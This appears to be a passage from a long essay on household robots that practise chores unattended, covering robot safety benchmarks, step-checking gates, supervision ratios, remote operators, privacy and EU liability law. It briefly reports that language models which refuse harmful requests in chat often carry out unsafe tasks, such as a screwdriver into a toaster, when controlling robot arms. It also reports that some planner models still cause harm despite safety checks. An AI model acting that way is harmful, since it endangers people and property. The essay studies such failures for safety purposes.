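People who write rules by hand will not think of everything that can go wrong in a kitchen. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes software that instead generates sets of rules, called constitutions, from real-world data and amends them to make the rules more nuanced. The researchers also used real visual scenes and hospital injury reports to create the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

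With the best generated constitution, a model's judgements matched human preferences 84.3% of the time. This was better than with no constitution or with the human-written ones, but about one judgement in six still didn't match. A mismatch could mean that the model was too cautious or too permissive, and only being too permissive puts the household's glasses at risk. The researchers also argue that people can read and change such rules, which matters for advance permission because a family can hardly consent to limits it can't read.

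Later versions of the benchmark test more than agreement with rules. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, covers common-sense facts about physical safety, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child.

ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of a reasoning model that directs a separate model controlling the robot's movements. The reasoning model must refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a useful addition, because AutoRT's filter had to either find a policy for each task or reject it. During unattended practice, though, nobody would be there to answer until morning, so the robot would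 have to treat the action as forbidden until then.

### Checking each action

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models trained to refuse harmful requests often fail to refuse them when controlling a robot. The researchers gave seven current models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a can of compressed air on a burner, and compared the models' refusals in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot.

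Some models still show restraint. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a test of six models on four of the same tasks, with 20 trials of each. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. But a family would be unwise to rely on a model's general training instead of rules for the robot.

AutoRT applied its rules before the robot moved, whereas *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps checking while the robot works. Its planning model must get approval for each step. Three checks, called gates, use a fast model that computes a safety score *s* between 0 and 1 from the current camera images. A gate allows the step only if *s* is above a threshold τ.

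The task gate checks the instruction before planning starts. The action gate checks each movement or skill that the planner proposes. During a longer skill, the commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours something, because the robot may not be able to undo either action. All three gates and the planner use the same written safety policy, which users can adapt to their surroundings.

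For the robot at the dishwasher, the commit gate would check the glass in the rack just before the gripper lets go. It might catch a glass that is about to tip over, but not a grip that is too tight, because it currently monitors only gripper opening and pouring.

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs of each. They counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counted even if the knife did not fall. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner, LEASH cut the harm rate from 11.2% to zero. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate fell from 18.5% to about 1.4%, and with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from 9.1% to 5.8%. With GPT-6 Luna, the weakest planner, it fell from 61.2% to 12.7%, and the remaining harm was partly due to unsteady arm movements. Each planner also completed more tasks safely with LEASH than without it, so the checks did not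 make the robots refuse everything. For the two strongest OpenAI planners, the checks added less than 2% to task time.

On a physical arm, four of the five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a planner that causes harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without harm. The other planner, Grok 4.7, caused harm in five of its 13 runs even with LEASH.

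The task gate alone blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation, close to the 55% that AutoRT's filter caught. When GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol was the planner, it refused the rest after reading the shared policy. A capable model therefore did the job that AutoRT's human operators had done. The team did not test the shared policy and the gates separately, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. The tests are also only indirect evidence about unattended practice, because people gave the instructions and no robot chose its own tasks or repeated a movement to learn it.

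### When rules or values conflict

Better checks do not settle what a robot should do when two rules conflict. Suppose a family tells an AutoRT robot to practise loading the cutlery, including the sharp knives. One rule requires it to obey, and another forbids it to touch sharp objects. The obedience rule has exceptions for orders that would injure people or damage the robot, but none for orders that would break the safety rules, so the language model has to decide which rule to follow.

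Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, studied how models choose between reasonable actions that favour different values. They created 8,707 household scenes, each with several such actions. In one, a robot sees spilled water in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall. It could mop the floor to prevent a fall or comfort her. The researchers based the people in the scenes on survey data covering 64 countries, generated the images with AI, and asked ten models used in robotics to choose an action.

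By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. Favouring safety would be useful in a robot that practises at night, but giving privacy less weight is a problem because the robot also carries cameras around the house when nobody can see where it points them.

Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When that value conflicted with a model's usual preference, the model chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Each scene has about seven possible actions, so a model choosing at random would be wrong about 85% of the time if only one action were right. The instruction therefore seems to have made little difference in these cases. The models had trouble both working out which action served the value and choosing an action they would not normally prefer.

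The 80% figure covers only values that went against a model's preferences, and the models had to weigh broad values rather than follow a specific ban such as "do not enter the study". It therefore doesn't show that household robots ignore 80% of their rules. Still, a family that puts privacy first would be better off closing the study door than relying on a sentence in the constitution. The benchmark also barely covers empty rooms, since only 2% of its images show a scene without people.

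## One person supervising several robots

When AutoRT's filter accepted a task it should have rejected, the human operator refused to carry it out. But paying one operator per robot would cost about as much as paying someone to do the chores, so developers want each person to supervise several robots. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can work without help and how long the person takes to help it.

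### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after the person stops paying attention to it. *Interaction effort* (IE) is roughly the time that the person must then spend on the robot before leaving it again. Each robot takes up a fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

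fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

Suppose a robot can practise handling glasses for eight minutes before it needs two minutes of help. Each robot takes up a fifth of one person's time, so that person can look after 8/2 + 1 = 5 robots. At any moment, four are working alone and the person is helping the fifth.

Either doubling the neglect time to 16 minutes or halving the help to one minute would raise the fan-out to nine. Olsen and Goodrich warn that developers can also increase neglect time by slowing a robot down. One person could in theory supervise nine robots running at half speed, but each would load half as many glasses.

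A robot's neglect time ends when its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level. For a robot crossing a field of obstacles, Olsen and Goodrich measure effectiveness by how fast it approaches its target, and they point out that a robot can score well while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a robot that loads glasses quickly but leaves them leaning in the rack would score well until it slid the rack in. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a robot's activity time in its equation instead of its neglect time. This could be badly misleading for practice at night, because a robot may stay active for hours when it isn't safe to ignore for even a few minutes.

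The formula can also give unrealistically high numbers if the interaction effort covers only hands-on work. HERO, the robot arm that undid its own tasks, needed an average of 1.03 seconds of human help per subtask. At roughly 39 to 65 seconds per subtask, that gives a fan-out of about 38 to 63 arms. But the 1.03 seconds leaves out the time it takes to notice that an arm needs help, walk over to it and work out what went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich expect this effort to grow with the number of robots, since the person has to remember what each one was doing.

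People also misjudge how long a robot can work by itself. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can actually work alone and the time its supervisor thinks it can. The actual time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In the study, the two most common older models both predicted more robots per person than people actually supervised.

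In the glass example, a nervous supervisor who checks every three minutes would have time for only 3/2 + 1 = 2.5 robots. One who trusts the robot to work alone for 15 minutes would leave it stuck for seven of them. Supervisors of practising robots will probably often check too soon or too late, because the outcomes of exploratory actions are hard to predict and each policy update may change how long the robot can be left alone.

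### When two robots need help at once

A fan-out of five holds only if the robots take turns, each needing help just as the person finishes with the last. Real robots would sometimes need help at the same time, and one of them would have to wait.

The table uses a standard queueing model to show how much this matters. Each robot still works alone for an average of eight minutes and then needs an average of two minutes of help, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. The robots get stuck independently, and the person helps them in the order they ask.

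| Robots per person | Requests that find the person busy | Average wait for help | Robots waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0.9 minutes | 0.3 |
| 5 | 69% | 2.5 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 94% | 6.5 minutes | 3.2 |

With five robots, an average of one is idle, even though the person is free 20% of the time. Going from five robots to eight adds less than one working robot, because most of the extra ones are waiting. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same levelling off and suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until the team stops getting more done.

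Waiting does little harm if the robot has stopped with the glass safely on the counter. But if the glass is slipping from its gripper, even two and a half seconds is too long to wait, let alone two and a half minutes. One person can therefore supervise several robots only if each robot can stop safely before it needs help.

The model's assumption that robots get stuck independently is also optimistic. Robots from one manufacturer may all run the same policy. If an update made that policy worse at gripping wet glasses, a lot of them could ask for help on the same night.

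### How AutoRT staffed its robots

In AutoRT, Ahn and colleagues had each person supervise three to five mobile robots. One person could supervise up to eight of the stationary robots because they had a smaller range of motion. At the busiest times, more than 20 robots ran at once. Twenty mobile robots would need four to seven supervisors at that ratio.

In AutoRT, at least one supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless the team had barricaded the workspace. So the robots had little supervision, but they were not practising unattended. In a kitchen, barriers are a poor substitute for a supervisor because they keep people away from the robot but don't stop it from breaking a glass it is holding.

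The supervisors also teleoperated the robots, so the team set the probability of AutoRT selecting teleoperation based on how many robots each person supervised. With three robots per person, AutoRT selected teleoperation less than a third of the time.

A small calculation shows the reason for that limit. Suppose all attempts last equally long and each of three robots asks for an operator a third of the time. On average, one robot would need the operator at any moment, but two or more would need the operator at once 7/27 of the time, or about 26%. If each robot asked only a fifth of the time, that would fall to about 10%.

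While supervisors drove one robot, they could give the others little attention. The team accepted that the robots working by themselves would get help less often, because it wanted teleoperation to produce at least as many recordings as it would with one person per robot. Teleoperation produced slightly more, because a robot could drive to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to reset the old one.

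People controlled the robots in 4% of the attempts, but those attempts accounted for 14% of the successes. The success counts in the table are estimates based on the published success rates.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | Approximate successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,390 | 86% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | 2,510 | 14% |
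| RT-2, the learned policy | 936 | 4.7% | 44 | 0.2% |

The picking program failed four times out of five, but it ran so often that it collected six times as many successes as the people did. That failure rate was acceptable in offices where staff had removed the dangerous objects, but a home robot with the same success rate would fail about 95 times in a night of 120 attempts. Ahn and colleagues ran RT-2 less often because of its low success rate, which they attributed to scenes and objects very different from those in its training.

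The automatic attempts may still have provided useful training data that the human ones did not. The team retrained an older policy, RT-1, on AutoRT's recordings and tested it on two tasks it had been bad at. After training on all the recordings, it picked things up from different heights in 3 of 24 tests, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. After training on only the teleoperated recordings, it again failed all 24 picking tests and wiped successfully in 2 of 10. A difference of three successes could easily be chance, so this is only weak evidence that thinly supervised attempts are worth collecting.

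### Deciding which robot to help

AutoRT allocated its operators' time mostly at random. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead asked which robot should get help first when many robots are learning from a few people. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training method in which a person takes over in situations that the robot's own actions have led to. The person's actions are added to the training data, so the robot learns what to do where it tends to go wrong. In Fleet-DAgger, all the robots share one policy, so a correction to one can improve them all.

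The software gives each robot a priority score at every time step and sends any free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. The person must stay for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even when someone is free. The researchers' own ranking method, C.U.R., takes its name from three reasons for helping:

- *Constraint violation*: the robot has reached a state from which it cannot continue, such as lying on the floor, and a person must reset it.
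- *Uncertainty*: the policy has little to go on, which the software estimates by training several versions of it on different parts of the data and measuring how much they disagree.
- *Risk*: a separate model, trained on recorded failures, estimates that the robot is likely to get stuck soon.

C.U.R. prioritizes robots in that order, with one exception. For an initial period, it leaves stuck robots idle and has people teach the others, because resetting a robot that still has a bad policy wastes people's time. This makes sense for a fleet, but a family whose robot is stuck might reasonably object to waiting while the company teaches other people's robots.

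To compare ranking methods, Hoque and colleagues defined the *return on human effort* (ROHE). With *M* people and *N* robots, it is the expected value of

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the researchers measured human time in units of 100 time steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose ten people look after 100 robots, which complete 6,000 tasks with 599 units of human time. The ROHE is 0.1 × 6,000/600 = 1. If the robots complete the same tasks with 299 units, the ROHE doubles to 2.

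ROHE has no separate penalty for damage. If a robot breaks a glass, it loses one success and perhaps takes a little of someone's time, however valuable the glass was. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical application might minimise constraint violations instead, which is probably closer to what a household would want.

The simulated tests of C.U.R. used 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. The supervisors were fully trained policies standing in for people. C.U.R. completed the most tasks during training and had the highest ROHE on all three, up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. One of those methods was easy to beat, because its supervisors only reset stuck robots and never taught them anything.

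The advantage looks smaller after training. The team ran the finished policies for another 10,000 time steps, with people resetting the robots but no longer teaching them. On the humanoid task, C.U.R.'s policy succeeded 771 times, compared with 746 for a policy trained by sending help to robots at random. On the cube task, the randomly helped policy did better, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. The random method used about as much human time on average as C.U.R., so ranking made people's time more productive during training but did not reliably produce a better policy.

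The cube task also showed a drawback of helping robots quickly. C.U.R. needed more resets there than the other methods, and Hoque and colleagues suspect this was because each reset gave a still clumsy hand another chance to drop the cube. Similarly, a supervisor who quickly resets every scene in a kitchen could increase the number of broken glasses.

The researchers also varied the number of simulated supervisors from one to 50. On the walking tasks, ten supervisors, or one for every ten robots, gave the best return on human effort. Robots completed more tasks with 25 or 50 supervisors, but the results for those two were almost equal. With only one, robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them. On the cube task, having more than five supervisors made no visible difference, so the best ratio depends heavily on the task.

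In a trial with real robots, two people supervised four arms, or only two arms per person. Each arm pushed a small cube to a target on a wooden board. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. One difficulty was that the policy could be uncertain about which push to make even when it didn't need help, because the supervisors, who were the researchers themselves, often chose arbitrarily among several equally good pushes.

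The arms were in two places half a mile apart, and people could steer them over the internet. But when a cube went out of reach, somebody had to move it back by hand. Hoque and colleagues also list simplifying assumptions, including that supervisors always know what is happening, switch between robots instantly and work without network delays. A person in an office supervising robots in homes would have none of these advantages.

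### One worker and many households

So far, home robots that depend on remote workers need much more help than AutoRT's did. At an early press demonstration, according to SMARTmania, 1X's NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. An operator in virtual-reality goggles controlled the robot during all of these tasks. A robot controlled this way has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is one.

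1X hopes to move past that stage. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described the first deliveries as an experiment in which customers help the robots learn. An opinion piece in The Robot Report recommends that 1X instead make remote work the product, with people operating robots in homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away. That could be a good business, but it would still need about one operator per robot.

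By a rough estimate, one remote worker could supervise a little under five robots that practise mostly by themselves. This assumes that an attempt and its reset take three minutes and that resets fail as often as HERO's did, 15.7% of the time, so each robot would need help about every 19 minutes. If the worker took five minutes to understand the scene and drive the robot through a repair, the fan-out would be 19/5 + 1, or about 4.8. This fan-out is at the top of AutoRT's range for mobile robots, and the estimate does not account for robots getting stuck at the same time.

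Five minutes may be too short, because a remote worker can only do what the robot can, whereas AutoRT's supervisors occasionally reset a scene by hand. If the glass is under a cupboard, or the robot has fallen over, someone in the house has to help.

Communication delay makes accidents even harder to prevent. A glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. If the video and the worker's command together take half a second to travel, the glass will break before the command arrives, even if the worker reacts instantly. Olsen and Goodrich compare a communication delay to a period of neglect, since the robot has to manage by itself in both cases. They suggest using methods developed for robots on slow connections, such as giving the robot a series of points to move to instead of steering it continuously. A remote worker could therefore stop practice after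 a breakage or correct a bad plan, but the robot would have to deal with a slipping glass by itself.

Remote supervision also lets a stranger see inside the house. According to SMARTmania, a 1X operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye level. 1X promises to blur people, but that doesn't hide letters on a table or dishes in the sink. An owner can keep a room private by keeping the robot out, but then the robot can't clean it.

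Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, where NEO can work better the more data owners choose to share. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement in which the company promised not to sell the data or use it to build profiles of customers, and to let customers opt out of helping to improve the robot. Børnich acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that a security breach is always possible. A breach would be worse than with an ordinary camera, because an intruder might be able to move the robot as well as watch through it.

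These press accounts describe remote operators, but 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not mention them or video from the robot. The policy covers the company's website and orders, and lists contact details, payment information and browsing data. A family would need separate written terms to find out who may watch, how long the company keeps recordings and whether one worker can see several homes at once.

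1X's safeguards also depend on someone being awake. The owner has to give the operator access, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, but nobody would see them while the household slept. A worker supervising practice in several homes would need permission to look in at any time during the night, so each family would have to agree in advance to being watched as well as to the practice. The owner also can't give that consent on behalf of a guest who comes downstairs at night.

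The family could give the worker access to the cameras only after the robot asks for help. This would protect the household's privacy for most of the night and let one worker cover more homes. But the worker would miss any failure the robot had not noticed, such as a glass left leaning in the rack.

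## What is gained and lost when nobody is home

Someone in the kitchen might catch a failure that both the robot and a remote worker have missed, but that person is also within reach of the robot's arms. Whether it is better for the robot to practice in an empty room depends on what the person would do there and how much of that can be done without them.

### What a person in the room does

A person watching a robot practise handling glasses can refuse an attempt before it starts, as AutoRT's operators did. Written rules and a task filter can replace some of those refusals, but only where somebody thought of the reason in advance. For example, an owner may know that the dishwasher rack has a loose wheel but never have written it down.

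The person can also stop a movement halfway. They are too slow to save a slipping glass, but they can stop the robot from pushing in the rack while a glass is leaning out of it. Force limits and camera checks could prevent some of these mistakes, but they might miss a slow one that takes little force, such as putting a damp tea towel on a warm hob. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that someone can press, as a backup to other safeguards.

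People notice damage without looking for it, because they hear a glass crack, smell hot plastic or step in water. Smoke alarms, water sensors and microphones that recognise breaking glass can detect some of this damage, but only if they are in the right place. A drip inside a cabinet, for example, may never reach a sensor on the floor. The robot could also photograph the kitchen before and after each attempt, for the owner to review at breakfast. The photographs would show a missing tumbler but probably not a hairline crack, and a leak would run all night before the owner saw them.

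A person who can clean up after an accident is harder to replace. A robot that has only practised loading has never swept up broken glass, so the clean-up would be another exploratory action, this time with sharp objects. The best substitute is probably for the robot to stop, leave the light on and send a message telling the family to wear shoes. But a pet, or a child who has no phone, could still step on the glass.

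An owner in the room can object when the robot reaches for the wrong cupboard. Advance permission and locked doors protect only the things the family thought about. A review the next morning can't replace consent, because the robot has already touched the object and the owner can only withdraw permission for next time. The owner may also have no right to offer some objects for practice, such as medicine a guest left on the counter.

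These comparisons somewhat overstate how well a person would watch the robot. Few people would watch closely through 120 attempts, and under the Machinery Regulation designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The realistic alternative to sensors is often someone who is half watching while doing something else, such as making dinner.

### Harm that grows until somebody finds it

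The main argument for an empty room is that the robot cannot strike or startle anyone who isn't there. The main argument against it is that damage can go on for longer. A simple formula separates the damage done at once from the damage that builds up:

total harm = initial damage + (damage per hour × hours until discovery)

A broken tumbler does almost no further damage as the hours pass unless somebody steps on the pieces, but with a leak, how long it runs matters much more than the initial damage.

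Suppose a robot practising at the dishwasher knocks a hose loose. This does $50 of damage at once and $200 more for every hour the water runs. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Where the household is | Time until discovery | Harm from the leak | Who the robot could still strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 1 minute | $53 | Anyone standing nearby |
| Awake in another room | 10 minutes | $83 | Anyone who walks in |
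| Asleep upstairs | 6 hours | $1,250 | Anyone who comes down |
| Out at work | 9 hours | $1,850 | Pets, or anyone home early |
| Away for a weekend | 60 hours | $12,050 | Pets, or a visitor with a key |

If people move from the kitchen to the next room, the harm rises by only $30 and they avoid most of the danger from the robot's arms. If they then go to bed, the harm rises by another $1,167. The risk of the robot striking people is therefore a good reason to keep them out of the kitchen while it practises, but a poor reason to wait until they are asleep or out.

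If practice causes a leak on one night in a thousand, sleeping through practice costs the household an average of about $1.20 a night more than standing in the kitchen. If the household would pay $10,000 to avoid an injury, it would be better off asleep if standing near the robot carried more than about a 1 in 8,400 chance of injury per night. That risk seems plausible for a humanoid that can fall over. Watching the robot also takes six hours of somebody's night, which are worth far more than $1.20.

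If a water sensor caught nine leaks in ten within five minutes, and either woke someone who could turn off the water or closed a valve itself, the average harm per leak while the family slept would fall from $1,250 to about $185. Two thirds of that $185 would come from the leaks the sensor missed.

The formula assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate, but a fire grows faster as it spreads and slows only when it runs out of things to burn. Fire also makes it matter much more whether the family is asleep upstairs or out. A smoke alarm can wake a sleeping family, whereas in an empty house there may be no one to hear it. But the sleeping family is also in danger from the fire, so unattended practice can injure people elsewhere in the house even when no one is in the kitchen for the robot to hit.

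The danger to a trapped pet depends on where it is trapped and for how long. A cat shut in a cupboard may be fine for several hours and in serious trouble after a day or two, but one shut in a running dishwasher has only minutes to be rescued. A robot that practises closing the dishwasher should therefore have no way to start it.

The robot can also keep causing damage itself. If a policy update made it chip every glass, and its cameras missed the chips, it would damage 20 glasses an hour at three minutes per attempt. If the robot had to stop after ten attempts until someone checked the results, it would damage at most ten glasses, even if every sensor failed. But it would stop after half an hour and lose most of the night's practice.

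### When the robot wrongly concludes that nobody is there

A robot that practises only in an empty kitchen needs a way to tell that the kitchen is empty. Each obvious method misses some people. Motion sensors can miss a person asleep on the sofa. Phone locations miss small children, guests and anyone whose battery has died. A camera on the robot sees only what is in front of it, so it would miss a toddler behind the kitchen island. The family's calendar won't show that a teenager has come home ill from school.

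Even a good detector will make some mistakes over a long period. Suppose someone comes into the kitchen on one night in 20, and the robot fails to notice them one time in 20. It will then keep practicing with a person in the room on one night in 400, or a little less than once a year. Stopping when nobody is there, for example because of a coat on a chair, only loses some practice time, so the robot should stop whenever it is in doubt.

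Pets make it harder to decide when a robot can practice unattended. Designers of burglar alarms often make motion sensors ignore animals to avoid false alarms. A robot with such a sensor would treat a kitchen with a cat in it as empty. A more sensitive sensor could prevent practice altogether if the cat likes the kitchen at night, so it is simpler to shut the cat out.

A closed door solves several of these problems if opening it stops the robot. Factories often put a switch that does this on the gate around a machine, and a household could put one on the kitchen door. The switch does not need to recognise a child, a guest or a dog. It fails if someone was already inside when the door closed, so the robot would have to search the room first. It also does not help in an open-plan house. The robot must stay stable when it stops, since a humanoid that loses power in mid-step may fall on the person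 who opened the door.

The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule about starting a machine. The person at the controls must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. An owner who starts practice from bed cannot see the kitchen, so the robot would have to check it. A warning tone at one in the morning would be a poor substitute, because it would wake the household and a toddler might still not move away. The rule protects only people, because the law defines a danger zone by the risk to a person.

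### Recalls, accidents and what households want

Recalls of robots that clean swimming pools provide some evidence about machines that people leave alone. *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 5,000 robots whose batteries can overheat. According to The Pool Nerd, a blog about pool equipment, the commission counted ten reports of overheating or fire, some while the robot was charging and some while it was not. Nine of the incidents caused property damage and none caused an injury. An earlier CPSC notice, *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025), covers about 32,660 machines whose power adapters can overheat.

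The ten reports describe nine damaged properties and no injuries. We would expect this if nobody was standing nearby, but ten reports are too few to show that people's absence prevented injuries. All of the faults were electrical, so they provide no evidence about what a robot might do while learning. They also aren't a reason to forbid practice in particular, because a family that forbids it will still leave its robot charging overnight.

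CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) covers about 3,660 hand-held vacuums with batteries that can catch fire. In Daily Hive's *Vacuum sold by major retailers recalled across Canada* (2026), the manufacturer says these incidents "cannot occur when the product is not in use". Someone is holding a hand-held vacuum whenever it is in use, so the person most likely to be burned is also there to put it down and call for help. A robot with the same fault, however, could start a fire in an empty house.

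A short search found no recall of an indoor robot vacuum over something it did while unattended, and no study of whether households prefer robots to work while they are out, but it was too short to rule out either. Scheduling a robot vacuum to run while its owners are away at least spares them the noise and having to step over the machine. But an owner who is happy to come home to a clean floor might feel differently about a robot that spent the afternoon learning to handle the glasses. It would be useful to survey people about finished chores and practice separately, then repeat the questions after telling them how long a leak could run while they were out.

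### Concern about robots that direct their own learning

In April 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported on robots that learn a task from a person and pass it on to other robots. According to NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026), the written version of the story, a team at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland had robot arms watch an instructor toss a ball into a container. The arms then copied the throw, adjusting it to their own bodies and positions. The experiment involved much less independence than the broadcast's introduction suggested. In The Public's Radio's transcript, the host introduces the story as raising questions about the risk of "letting robots be in charge of their own learning".

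Susan Schneider, who studies AI at Florida Atlantic University, told NPR that the work "immediately raises alarm bells in any AI safety researcher's mind". She worried that someone could turn later versions into weapons against people. Having an owner at home would do little to prevent that, which is a different danger from a clumsy robot breaking things while alone. Skill sharing is more relevant to practice at home, because one robot's bad habit could spread to other homes before anyone checks it.

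Sthithpragya Gupta, one of the Lausanne researchers, called for "regulatory frameworks on who operates a robot and how". The European Union already has some rules for machines that keep learning after they are sold, although it did not write them with night-time practice in mind.

### Safety rules for machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the law gives no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. A robot that rewrites its own skills would presumably count, and the word "partially" might extend the law to one that only adjusts where it lets go of a glass.

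The European Union's Regulation may not cover home robots at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the separate directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it may well exclude robot vacuums. A manufacturer could argue that a dishwashing humanoid with Wi-Fi is a household appliance too.

If the Regulation applies, a learning machine's control systems must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space could be the kitchen. The task is harder to define, because "housework" would hardly limit the robot, while "loading tumblers into the top rack" would. A robot that invents its own tasks would have to stay within whatever the manufacturer had defined, even if the family had given it wider permission.

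The Regulation also forbids any change to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, including changes made while it is learning. So a robot could learn a better place to put a glass but not raise its own force limit to a dangerous level. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to develop after sale. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe. The text does not require anyone to stand beside the machine, so a remote stop might be enough.

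These rules may not protect a family's glasses. The Regulation's general aims include protecting property and domestic animals where appropriate, but its safety requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Breaking the crystal is therefore not in itself a hazard, although leaving shards on the floor is. Designers must also pay particular attention to preventing anything the machine holds from falling. However, the requirements apply only where there is a corresponding hazard, and they allow for the limits of current technology, so this is not necessarily a ban on practising with glasses. Practising with plastic cups first would fit the rules much better.

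CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, describes further rules for autonomous machines. The machine must stay in a defined working area and send alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. If the same rules applied in a home, a sleeping owner could hardly be the supervisor unless the alerts woke them.

The rules are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the general AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment distinguishes AI meant to prevent harm from AI that only provides convenience. Software that detects a person in the kitchen would probably be in the first group, but a policy for loading glasses would not belong there just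 because it runs on the same robot.

That matters because third-party checks focus on safety functions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour among the products that a third party must assess. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to freeze the person detector and let only the glass-handling policy learn, which would also be safer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says manufacturers must assess risks now, before the new technical standards exist, and consider current science to limit their liability.

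International standards are also changing. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition of the standard, ISO 13482, was still current. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, a danger that is mostly absent when the kitchen is empty. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a planned standard for both service and industrial robots, was still at an early drafting stage in April.

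### Who pays for what a robot has learned

If a robot breaks the crystal at night, the family will want to know whether the manufacturer has to pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December that year to write the directive into national law, and the older rules continue to cover earlier products.

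Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that can update its robots would therefore find it hard to escape liability for a dangerous habit by arguing that the robot learned it in the household. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules out that defence.

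Compensation covers damage to private property, including crystal, but not damage to the robot itself. The family would still have to show that the robot was defective, and one broken tumbler in a hundred practice attempts may not be enough. That could depend on what the manufacturer told buyers to expect. A clear warning that practice sometimes breaks tumblers would weaken a claim over a tumbler, but probably not over a crystal glass the family had put off limits.

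Giving permission in advance does not waive these rights, because a contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A court may reduce the compensation if the family was partly at fault, for example if someone put the crystal among the glasses the family had approved for practice.

Proving any of this is harder when nobody saw what happened. The best record will often be the robot's log, which the manufacturer may hold. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance. Under the liability directive, however, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the family's claim is plausible. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.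 The same presumption applies if the family shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A family that lets its robot practise alone should therefore check beforehand what the robot records and how long the manufacturer keeps the data.

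## What can be proved about exploring with and without help

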